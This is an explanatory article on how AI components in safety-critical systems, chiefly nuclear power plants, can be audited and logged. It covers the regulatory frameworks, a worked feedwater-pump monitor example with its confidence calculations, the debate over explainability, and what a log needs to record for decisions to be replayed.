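# Auditing and Logging of AI Components in Safety-Critical Systems

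## Safety-critical systems and the AI components now entering them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or release hazardous material. Examples include reactor protection systems, aircraft flight controls, car brakes, infusion pumps and the relays that protect a power grid. Engineers have traditionally built these systems from hardware and software with responses specified in advance. Equipment vendors now also offer AI components, which get their behaviour from training on data, as neural networks do.

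Auditing an AI component means checking claims about it against evidence that does not depend on trusting the company that built it or the company that runs it. Much of that evidence comes from logs, which the system records automatically as it runs and which show, in time order, what it received and what it did. Both auditing and logging are demanding in nuclear power, because a plant must demonstrate that its equipment is safe before relying on it.

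### Layers of protection in a nuclear plant

A reactor has three fundamental safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel and confining radioactive material. The fuel still needs cooling after shutdown because decaying fission products produce about 6 or 7 percent of full power in the first moments and more than 1 percent an hour later.

Designers do not rely on a single device for any of these functions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts five levels of defence. The first is sound design and operation, which is meant to prevent faults. The second is control systems that correct deviations, and the third is safety systems that handle the accidents designers foresaw. The fourth is measures against severe accidents, and the fifth is emergency response outside the plant. For example, if the pumps that send water to the steam generators slow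 down, the ordinary control system first acts to restore the flow. If the water level keeps falling, the reactor protection system drops the control rods into the core (a reactor trip), and separate emergency pumps start. If those pumps also fail, staff have other means of cooling, and the containment building still separates the core from the public.

The layers give little protection if one cause can defeat several of them. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators name diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation as proven ways to keep the layers independent, and expect the same principles to hold for AI (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, 2024).

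Equipment also differs in its importance to safety. American rules mainly distinguish "safety-related" equipment, which the plant needs to shut down the reactor and limit releases in an accident, from everything else. IAEA and British practice sorts functions into three categories and the equipment that performs them into three classes. Equipment in a higher class must meet stricter design rules and undergo more testing. The main feedwater pumps of a pressurised-water reactor are usually below the top class because the emergency pumps back them up.

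The operator, which nuclear law calls the licensee, runs the plant and is responsible for its safety, even when it buys equipment from a vendor. The regulator sets requirements, examines the operator's demonstration that it has controlled the risks, grants or refuses permission, inspects, and can order a shutdown. An operator that buys an AI component must therefore justify to the regulator a product that the vendor probably understands better.

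Protective equipment is idle most of the time, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. Suppose faults require a reactor trip once every two years, and the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. Unprotected faults then occur at a rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 20,000 years. A second system that fails on one demand in 100 would cut the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, provided that the two fail independently. If both contain the same software error, their failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. A plant can also become less safe without any change in its protection system if demands become more frequent.

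A figure of that kind is one piece of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones that can each be checked. For a trip on low water level, these might be that the sensors read within a known error, that the logic acts at the set level, and that the rods fall within a set time. Test records and calculations support each claim. The argument does not automatically hold when the equipment is used elsewhere. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a computer-vision program that monitors for fire in an auxiliary building with no safety role. An operator who wants to reuse it in a room containing safety equipment has to consider the new conditions and the model's limits there.

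### What sets an AI component apart

A conventional protection system might have four sensors measuring the same quantity and trip the reactor when any two of them pass a limit. Each sensor either has or has not passed the limit, so the logic has sixteen possible input states, eleven of which call for a trip. An inspector can test all sixteen. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that control-room staff can memorise such logic and readily notice when it malfunctions, for instance by comparing one channel with another.

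A neural network, by contrast, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, passes the sums through simple functions and repeats this over many layers. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples in the training data closely enough, so no engineer chooses the weights one by one. This has four consequences that matter to an auditor.

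The first is the lack of a full written specification. The consultancy Adelard, which studied the problem for the British regulator, explains why in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026): if engineers could state the right response to every input, they could probably program the component without AI. Instead, they write down a broad aim, such as finding the people in an image, and the training data become the real specification. An auditor may therefore find no document that states what the component should do in an unusual condition, and nobody can list every possible failure without a complete account of correct behaviour.

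Dependence on data also determines where errors are likely. Adelard expect surprising behaviour most on inputs that the data represent poorly, such as those that arise when another component has failed. This is a problem for safety because plants run normally nearly all the time, so their records contain few of the faults that matter.

AI components are also opaque: even if the vendor hands over every weight, an auditor cannot tell from them why the network raised an alarm at 03:12. The network's output can also change abruptly between two similar inputs, so good results at both are weak evidence of how it behaves between them. Even 200 signals that are each only high or low allow about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ input combinations, compared with sixteen for the trip logic. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so the calculation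 above lacks a value for such a component.

Finally, retraining can alter a network's behaviour across all inputs, including those it handled well. With ordinary code, a programmer can usually identify which functions a correction affects. Adelard warn that retraining is likely to introduce new errors while removing old ones. Some components also continue learning in service. To justify using one, an assessor would have to show that every change it might make to itself is safe, which Adelard consider infeasible in most cases. Their analysis therefore mostly assumes a model that is fixed before deployment.

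### Four regions of use

How much these features matter depends on what the component does. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses into four regions along two axes: how serious a failure would be, and how much the AI does without a person. They distinguish autonomy from automation. A reactor protection system is automatic because it acts by itself but follows only rules that engineers fixed beforehand. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it to handle.

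| Region | Effect of failure on safety or security | Autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | Low: AI informs a person's decision | Search tool for old maintenance reports |
| Two | Minimal or none | High: AI acts with little or no supervision | Ventilation controller for a site office block |
| Three | Possibly significant | Low | Tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system |
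| Four | Possibly significant | High | AI-optimised control or protection algorithm |

The regulators supply the examples for regions three and four; the other two are illustrations. Regions three and four differ in whether there is time to check the output. In region three, staff can verify an output before anyone acts on it, but the check has to be robust because an undetected error could do serious damage, and a tool used at many reactors could repeat the same error at all of them. In region four, a person may be able to check the output in principle, but not soon enough, so if the AI fails, something more robust has to contain the failure.

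The regulators illustrate the lower half of the scheme with a hypothetical operator that uses AI to analyse maintenance data from the turbine plant and find jobs to drop. This could affect reactor safety even though the turbine is not a reactor safety system and the AI controls nothing. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip more often without good cause, and a turbine trip can cause a reactor trip. If demands on the protection system rise from one every two years to one a year, the rate of unprotected faults doubles.

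The case shows a weakness in any ranking by apparent importance, because the harm runs through a chain of ordinary plant behaviour that a review of the software alone would miss. The regulators suggest classifying a tool by asking whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether staff can verify its output by other means. Their scheme is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and it does not quantify risk. One country's acceptance of a use does not bind the regulators of the other two.

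### Deployed and announced in 2026

Most of the AI at work in American nuclear plants handles documents. Diablo Canyon in California was the first US plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. The laboratory helped the start-up Atomic Canyon train its search models. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon opened a wider service, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to commercial plants across the country. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute helped develop and validate it.

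*Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes one part of NIVA that answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and another that finds relevant operating experience. The sources include proprietary operating records and corrective procedures for equipment, according to *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (Axios, 2026). Southern Nuclear's employees instead built their own assistants for maintenance, operations and performance review, with thousands of documented uses, according to *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025).

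Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was an early adopter in NIVA's six-month pilot. The best figure for the whole fleet comes from *IEEE Spectrum*, which reports that vendors have offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors this year and that most have accepted (quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026). It adds that the language models from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn give their output to people and have no role in plant operations.

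That puts them in region one, at least while staff use them to find a document and then read it. If a technician asks how to repair an emergency pump and acts on the summary, the same tool moves towards region three. NIVA's troubleshooting assistant, which Atomic Canyon planned to pilot late in 2026, will come closer to region three.

There is less evidence of AI that monitors the equipment itself. Condition monitoring tracks the health of equipment through readings such as vibration and temperature, and anomaly detection flags readings that differ from what a model has learned to treat as normal. According to Verdantix's *Nuclear’s Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, AI at Constellation's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania flagged miscalibrated sensors before they caused costly power reductions, and the company is extending the pilot to its other plants. Verdantix is a consultancy,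 and its account emphasizes the projected savings of $80 million over three years.

Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID monitors a nuclear plant in real time, diagnoses faults and explains them to staff, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *Nuclear power is back and now AI can help manage the reactors*. According to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, no commercial plant had adopted it by April 2025.

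AI control of reactors is still only planned. The most developed plan is a road map, released by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July 2026, for using AI in its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), a reactor concept. The reactor's core cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, so an accelerator fires a beam at a target to release the extra neutrons. The planned uses of AI include fast simulation, early fault warning, digital safety assessment and intelligent control to keep the beam steady over long periods, according to Yicai's Chinese news brief *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026).

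Beam control would probably fall in region four, since the beam drives the reactor. The road map's top layer is "continuous evolution", which Sun and Zheng (2026), in *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, call continual learning. Adelard think this feature is nearly impossible to justify. He Yuan, the project's technical director, says the approach will reconcile opaque AI with strict nuclear safety. Nobody has yet tested that claim on the intended hardware, because the verification facility is still under construction (Institute of Modern Physics, *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems*, 2026).

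404 Media reported that US official Rian Bahran described a future of AI-driven nuclear development in a talk at an IAEA symposium. One slide set a goal of less than five percent human intervention in the normal operation of future plants. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the claims on the slides "quite concerning".

### An invented example: the feedwater-pump monitor

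A plant might plausibly buy a product that falls between the document assistants and the plans for AI control. In a hypothetical example, a vendor supplies a neural network that monitors the main feedwater pumps of a pressurised-water reactor. Ten times a second it reads 200 sensor channels, including vibration, bearing temperature, pressure, flow and motor current, for a total of 2,000 readings a second, or about 173 million a day. The vendor fixed the network after training, so it does not learn in service. When the readings resemble the start of a fault, it warns the control-room staff, who decide whether to slow the pump, switch to a spare or carry on.

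This looks like region one. A false warning takes up some staff time, and a missed fault leaves the staff no worse off than before they had the network, as long as they keep up their own checks. But CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people who find a system usually right can stop monitoring it, and then no longer serve as its backup. The operator might also inspect the pumps less often because the network is monitoring them. A missed fault could then end in a lost pump and a reactor trip, much as in the turbine case.

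A variant of the product can trip the pump by itself. It could save a failing bearing faster than a person could, but a false trip cuts the flow of water to the steam generators. The vendor would classify the variant under region two and cite the emergency pumps. An assessor could reply that every false trip risks a demand on those pumps, and that identical networks on all the main pumps might trip them together. To settle this, they would need to know how often the network stops a healthy pump, in what conditions, and whether the version in the plant is the one the vendor tested.

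## What it means for an AI component to be auditable

A neural network can be easy to audit on one point and impossible to audit on another. An outsider can compare two files to find out whether a plant is running the version the vendor tested. Finding out how often that version will miss a failing bearing is much harder, and the plant's records may not be enough.

It therefore helps to define a component as auditable with respect to a specific claim, by a specific auditor, from a body of evidence, and to a stated confidence. The evidence cannot rest on the vendor's or the operator's word. The audit must also be able to show that the claim is false, since a test that every network would pass gives no information about the one being audited. An auditable component can still perform badly. For example, if the logs show forty false warnings a month, an auditor can use them to establish that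 the claim "fewer than one a month" is false.

### How each term changes the answer

Suppose the operator of the pump monitor has three months of complete logs and the pumps' maintenance reports, and the network gave no false warnings in that time. The vendor claims fewer than one false warning a month. If the true rate were one a month and false warnings came at random, the chance of seeing none in three months would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. An auditor can accept the claim at 95 percent confidence, at least for conditions like those in that period.

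The vendor may also claim that the network misses fewer than 5 percent of bearing faults. The same logs cannot be used to test this claim, because the bearings were healthy throughout the three months and there were no faults to miss.

To check the claim about missed faults, the auditor needs evidence from real faults. Suppose the plant has records of six that the vendor did not use in training, and the network catches all six. A network that missed 39 percent of faults would still catch six in a row about one time in twenty, so at 95 percent confidence the auditor can only rule out miss rates above 39 percent. To support the vendor's figure, the auditor would need 59 faults without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. One plant is unlikely to have that many. The auditor could add records from other plants if their pumps and sensors are similar enough.

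The number of faults needed also depends on the required confidence. At 90 percent confidence, 45 faults without a miss are enough, while 99 percent requires 90. An auditor with 50 recorded faults, all caught, could confirm the claim at 90 percent confidence but not at 95.

Whether a component is auditable also depends on who the auditor is. The operator's quality engineer can compare files and read maintenance reports, but may be unable to tell whether some of the vendor's test faults were also in the training data. A machine-learning specialist could tell from the training records, but one working outside the vendor might get only the network's outputs. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes this as the basic limit of external audits, because companies often protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. The vendor's own specialists have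 all the access they need, but anyone relying on their findings has to trust the vendor.

### Terms often confused with auditability

Five other properties often appear beside auditability in rules and product literature.

| Term | Meaning | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The vendor or operator discloses information about the component | The vendor publishes the network's intended use and known limits |
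| Explainability | A person can understand why the component gave a particular output | The display shows which sensor readings led to a warning |
| Traceability | Records connect an output or design choice to its origins | A warning leads back to a model version, its training data and the requirement behind it |
| Reproducibility | The same version gives the same output for the same input | A replay of Tuesday's readings produces Tuesday's warning |
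| Accountability | A person or organisation answers for the component and its effects | The operator answers to the regulator for a missed fault |

Raji and colleagues note that the organisations that design and deploy an algorithm can be accountable, but the algorithm itself cannot, because it is not a moral or legal agent. They take the idea of traceability from aerospace, where engineers link each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. These links are harder to make with AI because the origin of a large dataset is often unclear and engineers cannot readily connect a weight to a requirement.

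All five properties can help an auditor, but a component can have any of them and still leave an important claim unchecked. For example, a vendor that publishes an accuracy figure is being transparent, but others have to take the figure on trust until someone outside the vendor can test it.

Suppose a neural network monitors a pump, and the operator logs every sensor reading, the model version, every warning and what the staff did next. With these logs, an auditor can count false warnings, replay an incident and measure how long staff took to respond, even if the network does not explain its warnings. The auditor can also experiment, for example by replaying the readings with the motor current set to its normal value to see whether the warning disappears. It is still difficult to predict how the network will behave in conditions that the logs do not cover.

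Now suppose the vendor adds a language model that writes a reason beside each warning, such as "rising vibration at the outer bearing suggests a loss of lubrication", but the system saves neither the readings nor the text. Staff may find this version easier to trust, but the explanation is itself a claim that needs evidence. After a pump failure, an auditor could not check whether vibration was rising, or whether the network would have given the same warning if vibration had been steady. The auditor could still test the product on new data, but could establish almost nothing about the incident.

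A third monitor gives exactly its original output in every replay. This establishes that the stored model and inputs match what ran in the plant, but not that the output was correct. The vendor trained and tested the network only on readings from full-power operation, so it may be unreliable during start-up, when flow and vibration differ. Successful replays at full power would not reveal this. If the records show the power level at which the vendor collected each reading, an auditor can at least find that the claim "accurate at all power levels" has no support.

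### Audits of process, product and operation

Auditors can examine a component's development, the finished component, or its use. In a process audit of the pump monitor, they would sample the vendor's records to see whether engineers kept the test faults out of the training data and whether anyone approved the latest retraining. In a product audit, they would run the finished version on faults the vendor had never seen. In an operational audit, they would visit the plant to check which version is running, whether all 200 channels are connected correctly, and what staff do when a warning appears.

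A good result in one kind of audit does not guarantee a good result in another. A vendor can follow every written procedure and still produce a poor network if the procedures never called for data from start-up. A good network can give bad warnings if an electrician swaps two vibration channels. An IEEE software standard, which Raji and colleagues cite, defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether processes and products conform to the applicable rules, standards, plans and procedures.

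### "Audit" in American nuclear law

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the word mainly in the process sense. Its quality-assurance rules date from 1970 and consist of eighteen criteria in *Appendix B to Part 50*. The rules define quality assurance as all the planned and systematic actions needed for adequate confidence that equipment will perform satisfactorily in service.

Criterion XVIII requires a comprehensive system of planned and periodic audits to verify compliance with every aspect of the quality-assurance programme and to determine whether the programme is effective. Trained people "not having direct responsibilities in the areas being audited" must carry out the audits using written procedures or checklists. They must document the results, and the managers responsible for the audited area must review them. Follow-up must include a new audit of the deficient area where the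 results warrant it.

Such an audit covers the programme, so an auditor could confirm, without running the network, that engineers tested the pump monitor by the approved procedure. Other criteria cover the product. Criterion III requires someone other than the original designers to verify the design, and Criterion XI requires tests against written acceptance limits. Criterion VII requires documentary evidence of conformity to be at the plant before anyone installs or uses purchased equipment. Criterion XVII requires the plant to keep records, including operating logs and audit results.

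An independent auditor can work for the company under audit, as long as he or she has no direct responsibility for the area being audited. Criterion I also requires quality staff to have enough authority to raise problems and enough independence from cost and schedule. The operator may hire others to do the work but remains responsible for it.

NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections that led to formal findings under Criterion XVIII, including one in 2023 at the fuel manufacturer Global Nuclear Fuel – Americas. But Appendix B covers only activities that affect safety-related functions. A monitor that only gives warnings about the main feedwater pumps would probably fall outside it, since those pumps are usually not safety-related. The operator would then have to require equivalent audits in the purchase contract.

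In July 2026 the NRC proposed a voluntary alternative, Appendix T, for new plants that repeat a design already built and operated. It would replace Criterion XVIII with "independent assessments" that measure the quality of items and services as well as the adequacy of the work. Assessors would need technical knowledge of the area they assess, whereas Appendix B requires only appropriate training. This could improve audits of AI, because a person trained to audit welding records may not notice that a vendor tested a network on its own training data.

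The proposal could also reduce outside scrutiny of vendors. It would remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), although the operator would still have to audit them. The NRC's own expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, find in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that Appendix T adequately meets the purpose of Appendix B. However, they note that the software requirement mentions only safety functions under the conditions that the plant's design must withstand, so it would miss digital equipment that is not safety-related but still contributes to defence in depth. This could easily include an AI monitor. As of 1 September, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 26 February 2027, according to Nuclear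 Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

### "Audit" in AI governance

Writers on AI governance have used the word more loosely. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed in 2020 that a company's own employees audit an AI system before launch. Their procedure has five stages. In scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm. In mapping, they work out who built it and how it could fail. They then gather the design and data records (artifact collection), test the system, and reflect on the results, which may lead the company to abandon the system.

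The standard for such an audit is the company's declared ethical principles. Raji and colleagues distinguish meeting these principles from reliability, using the example of a power plant that produces electricity consistently while polluting its surroundings. They apply the procedure to two imaginary products, a screening tool for child abuse and a photo booth that detects smiles. They also allow auditors to write missing documents themselves. This is practical in a company with poor records but would be awkward under nuclear rules, because an auditor who supplies the evidence becomes partly responsible for the area under audit.

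*Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco et al., 2021) instead called for auditors from outside the company. It proposed that audits cover risk assessments before use, audit trails from operation, and compliance with the law where the system runs. This is closer to what a nuclear regulator expects of a vendor's product, but neither proposal was legally binding.

The most recent broad statement is the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of an international meeting held that May. A companion report sets out ten principles for autonomous agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long series of actions. The third principle, auditability, requires that an agent's decisions and actions remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after its work. Developers should record inputs, outputs,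 tool use and reasoning traces, and the companies that deploy agents should protect those records against undetected changes.

This principle mainly concerns claims about what an agent did. It does not specify a level of confidence, and an "authorised party" need not be independent of the company that runs the agent. A pump monitor with complete records and exact replay could satisfy the principle even if the vendor had trained it only on full-power data. Investigators need to reconstruct the component's decisions after an accident, but doing so does not show that it will detect future faults.

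### Whether an audit requires an explanation

One view is that an output must be explainable to be auditable. Its proponents worry that a neural network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose that all the bearing faults in the training data came from one pump, whose motor drew a slightly high current. The network might learn to react to the current and ignore the vibration. It would then score well in tests on that pump and fail on others. Proponents add that only an explanation can expose such a shortcut, and that neural networks do not provide explanations an engineer can check.

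The opposing view is that safety depends on what a component does. Doctors could see aspirin's effects, so they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, tests can show whether a network behaves well enough in stated conditions, and independent layers of defence can contain the failures that tests miss.

Shortcuts are a real danger, but an auditor can also find them without an explanation. The auditor can replay the faults with a normal motor current or test the network on a different pump. The training records might also show that every fault came from the same machine. Raji and colleagues quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas, who say people should seek explanations of how a model came about as well as of the model itself. Explanations still help auditors decide what to test. With 200 channels, there are 19,900 possible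 pairs, so an auditor with no idea where to look may never try the right one.

Existing rules give some support for relying on tests. Criterion III of NRC's Appendix B accepts a suitable testing programme as one way to verify a design and does not require an explanation of each result. But it does require a prototype to be tested "under the most adverse design conditions". Engineers can work out that these are the highest pressure and temperature for a pump casing, but nobody knows which combination of readings is the worst for a neural network. The shortage of recorded faults also limits testing.

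Independent layers avoid part of this problem because they change the claim that needs checking. In the earlier calculation, the protection system alone kept unprotected faults to one in 20,000 years. That figure holds even if an assessor assumes the pump monitor misses every fault, but only if the monitor does not weaken another layer or create extra demands, as the version that trips pumps by itself could.

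An auditor would therefore have to check how often the monitor trips a healthy pump, whether the other layers use the same sensors, and whether staff have reduced their own inspections. These checks don't require explaining any single output, but they can require a lot of operating experience. Showing at 95 percent confidence that false trips occur less than once in ten years per pump takes about 30 pump-years of operation without a false trip.

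The second view is stronger where other equipment can contain any failure of the AI. It is much weaker when the operator wants to rely on the network, for example to inspect bearings less often. The auditor then has to judge how the network will behave in untested conditions, and knowing why it gives its answers would help.

### The first RegLab exercise

Regulators and industry worked through a case much like the pump monitor in the International RegLab Project, run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). RegLab is a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies discuss how existing regulation would apply to a hypothetical use of a new technology. A sandbox is not a short cut through regulation or an endorsement of a product (Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*). An earlier pilot considered AI that sets a plant's maintenance schedule and AI that writes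 safety documents.

About 30 regulators, operators, vendors and technologists met in Toronto on 23 and 24 October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. The organisations in the project came from Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. For the first full exercise, participants imagined an AI system that monitors many sensors in real time and finds departures from normal behaviour. Its aims were to detect faults early, manage changing risk, schedule maintenance by risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how participants examined the proposed use over two workshops, along with a mock case for its safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection.

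According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that explainability is valuable but insufficient on its own where the safety stakes are high. AI systems should "show their working" with quantifiable and auditable justifications, and defence in depth remains fundamental. Participants also wanted data to be representative and well governed, not merely available.

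Participants were most cautious about the fourth aim, using AI to justify operation closer to the limits. Nuclear News reports that they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use. Options included having fixed rules or a physics model corroborate the AI's output, or using AI only as a second analysis beside conventional methods. Participants also suggested verifying data independently and setting tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

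The exercise does not settle the dispute over explanations, because explainability could be insufficient and still necessary, and the participants considered it generally important. Their conclusions are also a small group of experts' judgements about an imaginary system, with no tests of a real one. The report recommends new working groups on verification and validation standards, the practical boundaries of AI use and the management of remaining risk, which suggests that much of the method for judging a "quantifiable" justification is still missing.

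For the pump monitor, such a justification might read: "Vibration at the outer bearing is 7.1 mm/s, compared with the usual 2.8 at this load. Inspectors found a damaged bearing after 41 of the last 50 warnings with a similar score." An auditor can check the vibration reading against the sensor record and the inspection results against maintenance reports. If all 50 warnings came at full power, the auditor can see that the 82 percent success rate is weak evidence that a warning during start-up is correct.

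## What a log must contain to reconstruct a decision

Suppose the neural network that monitors the feedwater pumps gives a warning at 03:12, and the control-room staff slow a pump seven minutes later. The plant loses output for the rest of the night. Investigators want to know whether the warning was justified and whether the staff responded well. The log must record the network's inputs and outputs, which version was running, what other devices did, and what people saw and did.

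### From questions to fields

Before sensor readings from the pump reach the network, software fills gaps, converts units and puts all 200 channels on a similar scale. This preprocessing can introduce errors, so the log needs the values from before and after it. Investigators could not detect a wrong conversion factor from the processed values alone, and if they had only the raw readings, they would have to assume that the preprocessing worked as documented.

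The log should contain a hash of the network file as well as its version number, because someone can load the wrong file under the right label. A hash is a short code that a program computes from the file and that changes if the file does. The log should also record settings outside the network, including the warning threshold and the sensor map. The network will give fewer warnings at a threshold of 0.90 than at 0.80, and the sensor map links each wire to an input.

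The network outputs a score, and other software issues a warning when the score passes the threshold. The log should contain the score and the uncertainty that the system calculated for it. With the score, investigators can tell whether a missed fault scored just below the threshold or far below it. The log should also include scores from periods without warnings, because otherwise an investigator who finds no entry cannot tell whether the network detected no fault or had crashed.

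If a plant uses a runtime monitor, a separate and usually simpler device that checks the network's inputs or outputs and can override it, the log should record the monitor's verdict. Otherwise, investigators may blame the network for a missing warning that the monitor had blocked. The log should also record the states of other alarms and protective devices, since staff may have been responding to one of those.

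The log should record both the network's output and what the screen displayed, because a warning can fail to reach the display or arrive among forty others. It should also record when the staff acknowledged the warning, what they did to the plant and what reason they gave.

The clocks that timestamp all these entries must be synchronised. Suppose the network's clock runs two seconds ahead of the protection system's clock. If the network gives a warning at 03:12:05 and a pump trips at 03:12:06, the logs will show the warning at 03:12:07, and the network will appear to have reacted to the trip.

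### One complete record

The table gives a full record for the invented warning. The system makes ten records a second, so this is one of 864,000 it made that day.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 115,275 |
| Time of readings | 9 June, 03:12:07.400, with the clock within 1 millisecond of the plant's reference |
| Model | Version 4.2, with the hash of its file |
| Configuration | Warning threshold 0.80; preprocessing version 2.3; sensor map revision 17 |
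| Plant state | 62 percent power and rising; pumps A and B running, C on standby |
| Raw inputs | All 200 readings, including 7.1 mm/s for vibration at pump B's outer bearing |
| Input quality | No new value from pump B's motor-current sensor for 4 seconds |
| Preprocessed inputs | All 200 scaled values, including 3.44 for the vibration; last motor-current value reused |
| Random seed | 48213 |
| Output | Fault score 0.86; range 0.71 to 0.93 |
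| Runtime monitor | Power outside the tested range of 80 to 100 percent; warning allowed, with a caution |
| Other devices | Fixed vibration alarm inactive (limit 9.0 mm/s); no trip signal |
| Alarm shown | 03:12:07.650, panel 3, with sound: "Pump B bearing: possible fault. Outside tested range" |
| Human response | Staff acknowledged at 03:12:31, sent a technician at 03:14:05 and slowed the pump at 03:19:40, after a handheld meter read 7.0 mm/s |

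The preprocessing software subtracts the usual vibration, 2.8 mm/s, from the measured 7.1 mm/s and divides the result by the typical variation, 1.25 mm/s, to get 3.44. To estimate uncertainty, the system runs the network 20 times, switching off different parts at random each time. The score is the average of the 20 results, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest. The seed is the number from which the computer generates these random choices.

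The record largely supports the staff's decision, because they confirmed the vibration with a second instrument before acting. It gives less support to the network's output, because the network was operating outside its tested range with a motor-current value four seconds old, and some of the 20 runs scored below the threshold.

The human response came minutes after the rest of the record, so the system should write it as new entries with the same record number instead of reopening the original. Some fields refer to documents outside the log, such as revision 17 of the sensor map. The audit trail consists of the log and the design, test, change and human-decision records needed to interpret it.

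### How much to record, and when

The raw readings take up little space. At 4 bytes per reading, 200 channels with 10 readings a second each produce 8,000 bytes a second, which is about 0.69 gigabytes a day or 252 gigabytes a year. Storing the preprocessed values as well doubles the yearly total to about 505 gigabytes, which still fits on one ordinary disk. A single compressed video stream at 4 megabits a second takes about 15,800 gigabytes a year, more than 60 times as much as the raw readings from all the pump sensors.

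A log needs far more storage if investigators need the raw signal behind each vibration reading. Values recorded ten times a second are only summaries of that signal. Engineers who diagnose bearings often sample vibration thousands of times a second, because a damaged bearing produces rapid, repeated shocks. If 20 sensors each took 20,000 samples a second at 4 bytes a sample, they would produce 1.6 million bytes a second, or about 50,000 gigabytes a year.

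An operator might record such a signal only around certain events. The recorder keeps the latest ten minutes in a pre-event buffer, where new data replace the oldest. When a trigger occurs, the recorder saves the buffer and continues for another five minutes. Without the buffer, the recording would begin only after a fault had produced its first effects. Each event takes up 1.44 gigabytes.

The choice of trigger can bias the evidence. If the recorder saves data only when the network issues a warning, it saves nothing when the network misses a fault. Suppose the pumps at several plants develop twelve bearing faults in a year, and the network warns of nine. The saved recordings contain only those nine, so the network seems to have caught 100 percent of the faults when it caught 75 percent. The three missing recordings are also the ones engineers most need to improve the network.

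Triggers that do not depend on the network reduce this problem. The recorder could also respond to a pump trip, the fixed vibration alarm, a reactor trip or a button in the control room, and save some periods at random. These triggers would still miss a slowly developing fault that an inspector finds three weeks later. To catch one, the operator needs continuous recordings that go back at least to the previous inspection. The 8,000-byte stream is small enough to keep in full, so there is little reason to use triggers in the pump monitor except for the high-speed vibration signal.

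### Replay

An auditor can use the log to replay the decision on the same model version. For the 03:12 warning, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Retrieve version 4.2 and check that its hash matches the one in the log.
2. Set up the same supporting software, preprocessing version, sensor map and threshold.
3. Load the raw readings. If the network uses the past minute of data, the readings must start at 03:11:07.
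4. Run the preprocessing and compare the results with the logged values.
5. Run the network with the logged seed and compare the score and its range.
6. Apply the threshold and the runtime monitor's rules, and compare the result with the alarm on the display.

The first point where the values differ helps locate the problem. If the preprocessed values match but the scores do not, the fault is probably in the model, the seed or the computer, so the auditor can check those before the sensors.

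One common reason a replay fails is that the log doesn't record how the inputs were preprocessed. In the example, the software reused an old motor-current value. If a technician had since changed the software to fill gaps with an average, the replay would give the network a different input. An auditor would need the preprocessing version from the log to explain the difference.

Random sampling causes a similar difference. The pump network switches off different parts in each run, and a language model usually chooses each word at random from several likely ones. The same seed reproduces these choices only if the software uses the random numbers in the same order. If reproducing that order is impractical, the auditor can run the component many times and check whether the original output falls among the results, although this is weaker evidence.

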